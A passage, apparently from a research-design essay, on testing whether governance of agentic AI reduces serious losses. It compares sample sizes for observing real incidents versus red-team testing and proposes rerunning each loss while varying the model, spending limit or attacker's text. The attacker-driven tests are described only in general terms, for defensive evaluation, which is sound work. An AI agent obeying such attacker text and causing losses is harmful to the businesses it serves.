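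Waiting for real incidents would require far more companies than testing does. If 2% of units had a serious incident in a year and governance halved that rate, a study would need about 2,300 units with governance and 2,300 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If testers could cause a serious loss in 20% of units without governance and 10% of units with it, about 200 of each would be enough, which is why the design above needs 400 units in total.

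After each loss, the researchers could rerun the case using the method from *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, changing one thing, such as the model, the spending limit or the attacker's text. This would help show which part of the governance programme had worked, since a spending cap might account for nearly all of the benefit and the quarterly reviews for none.

The commercial version would need a longer trial with real work. Each unit would decide how much to delegate, and after a year the researchers would compare the groups' profits, minus losses and the cost of governance.
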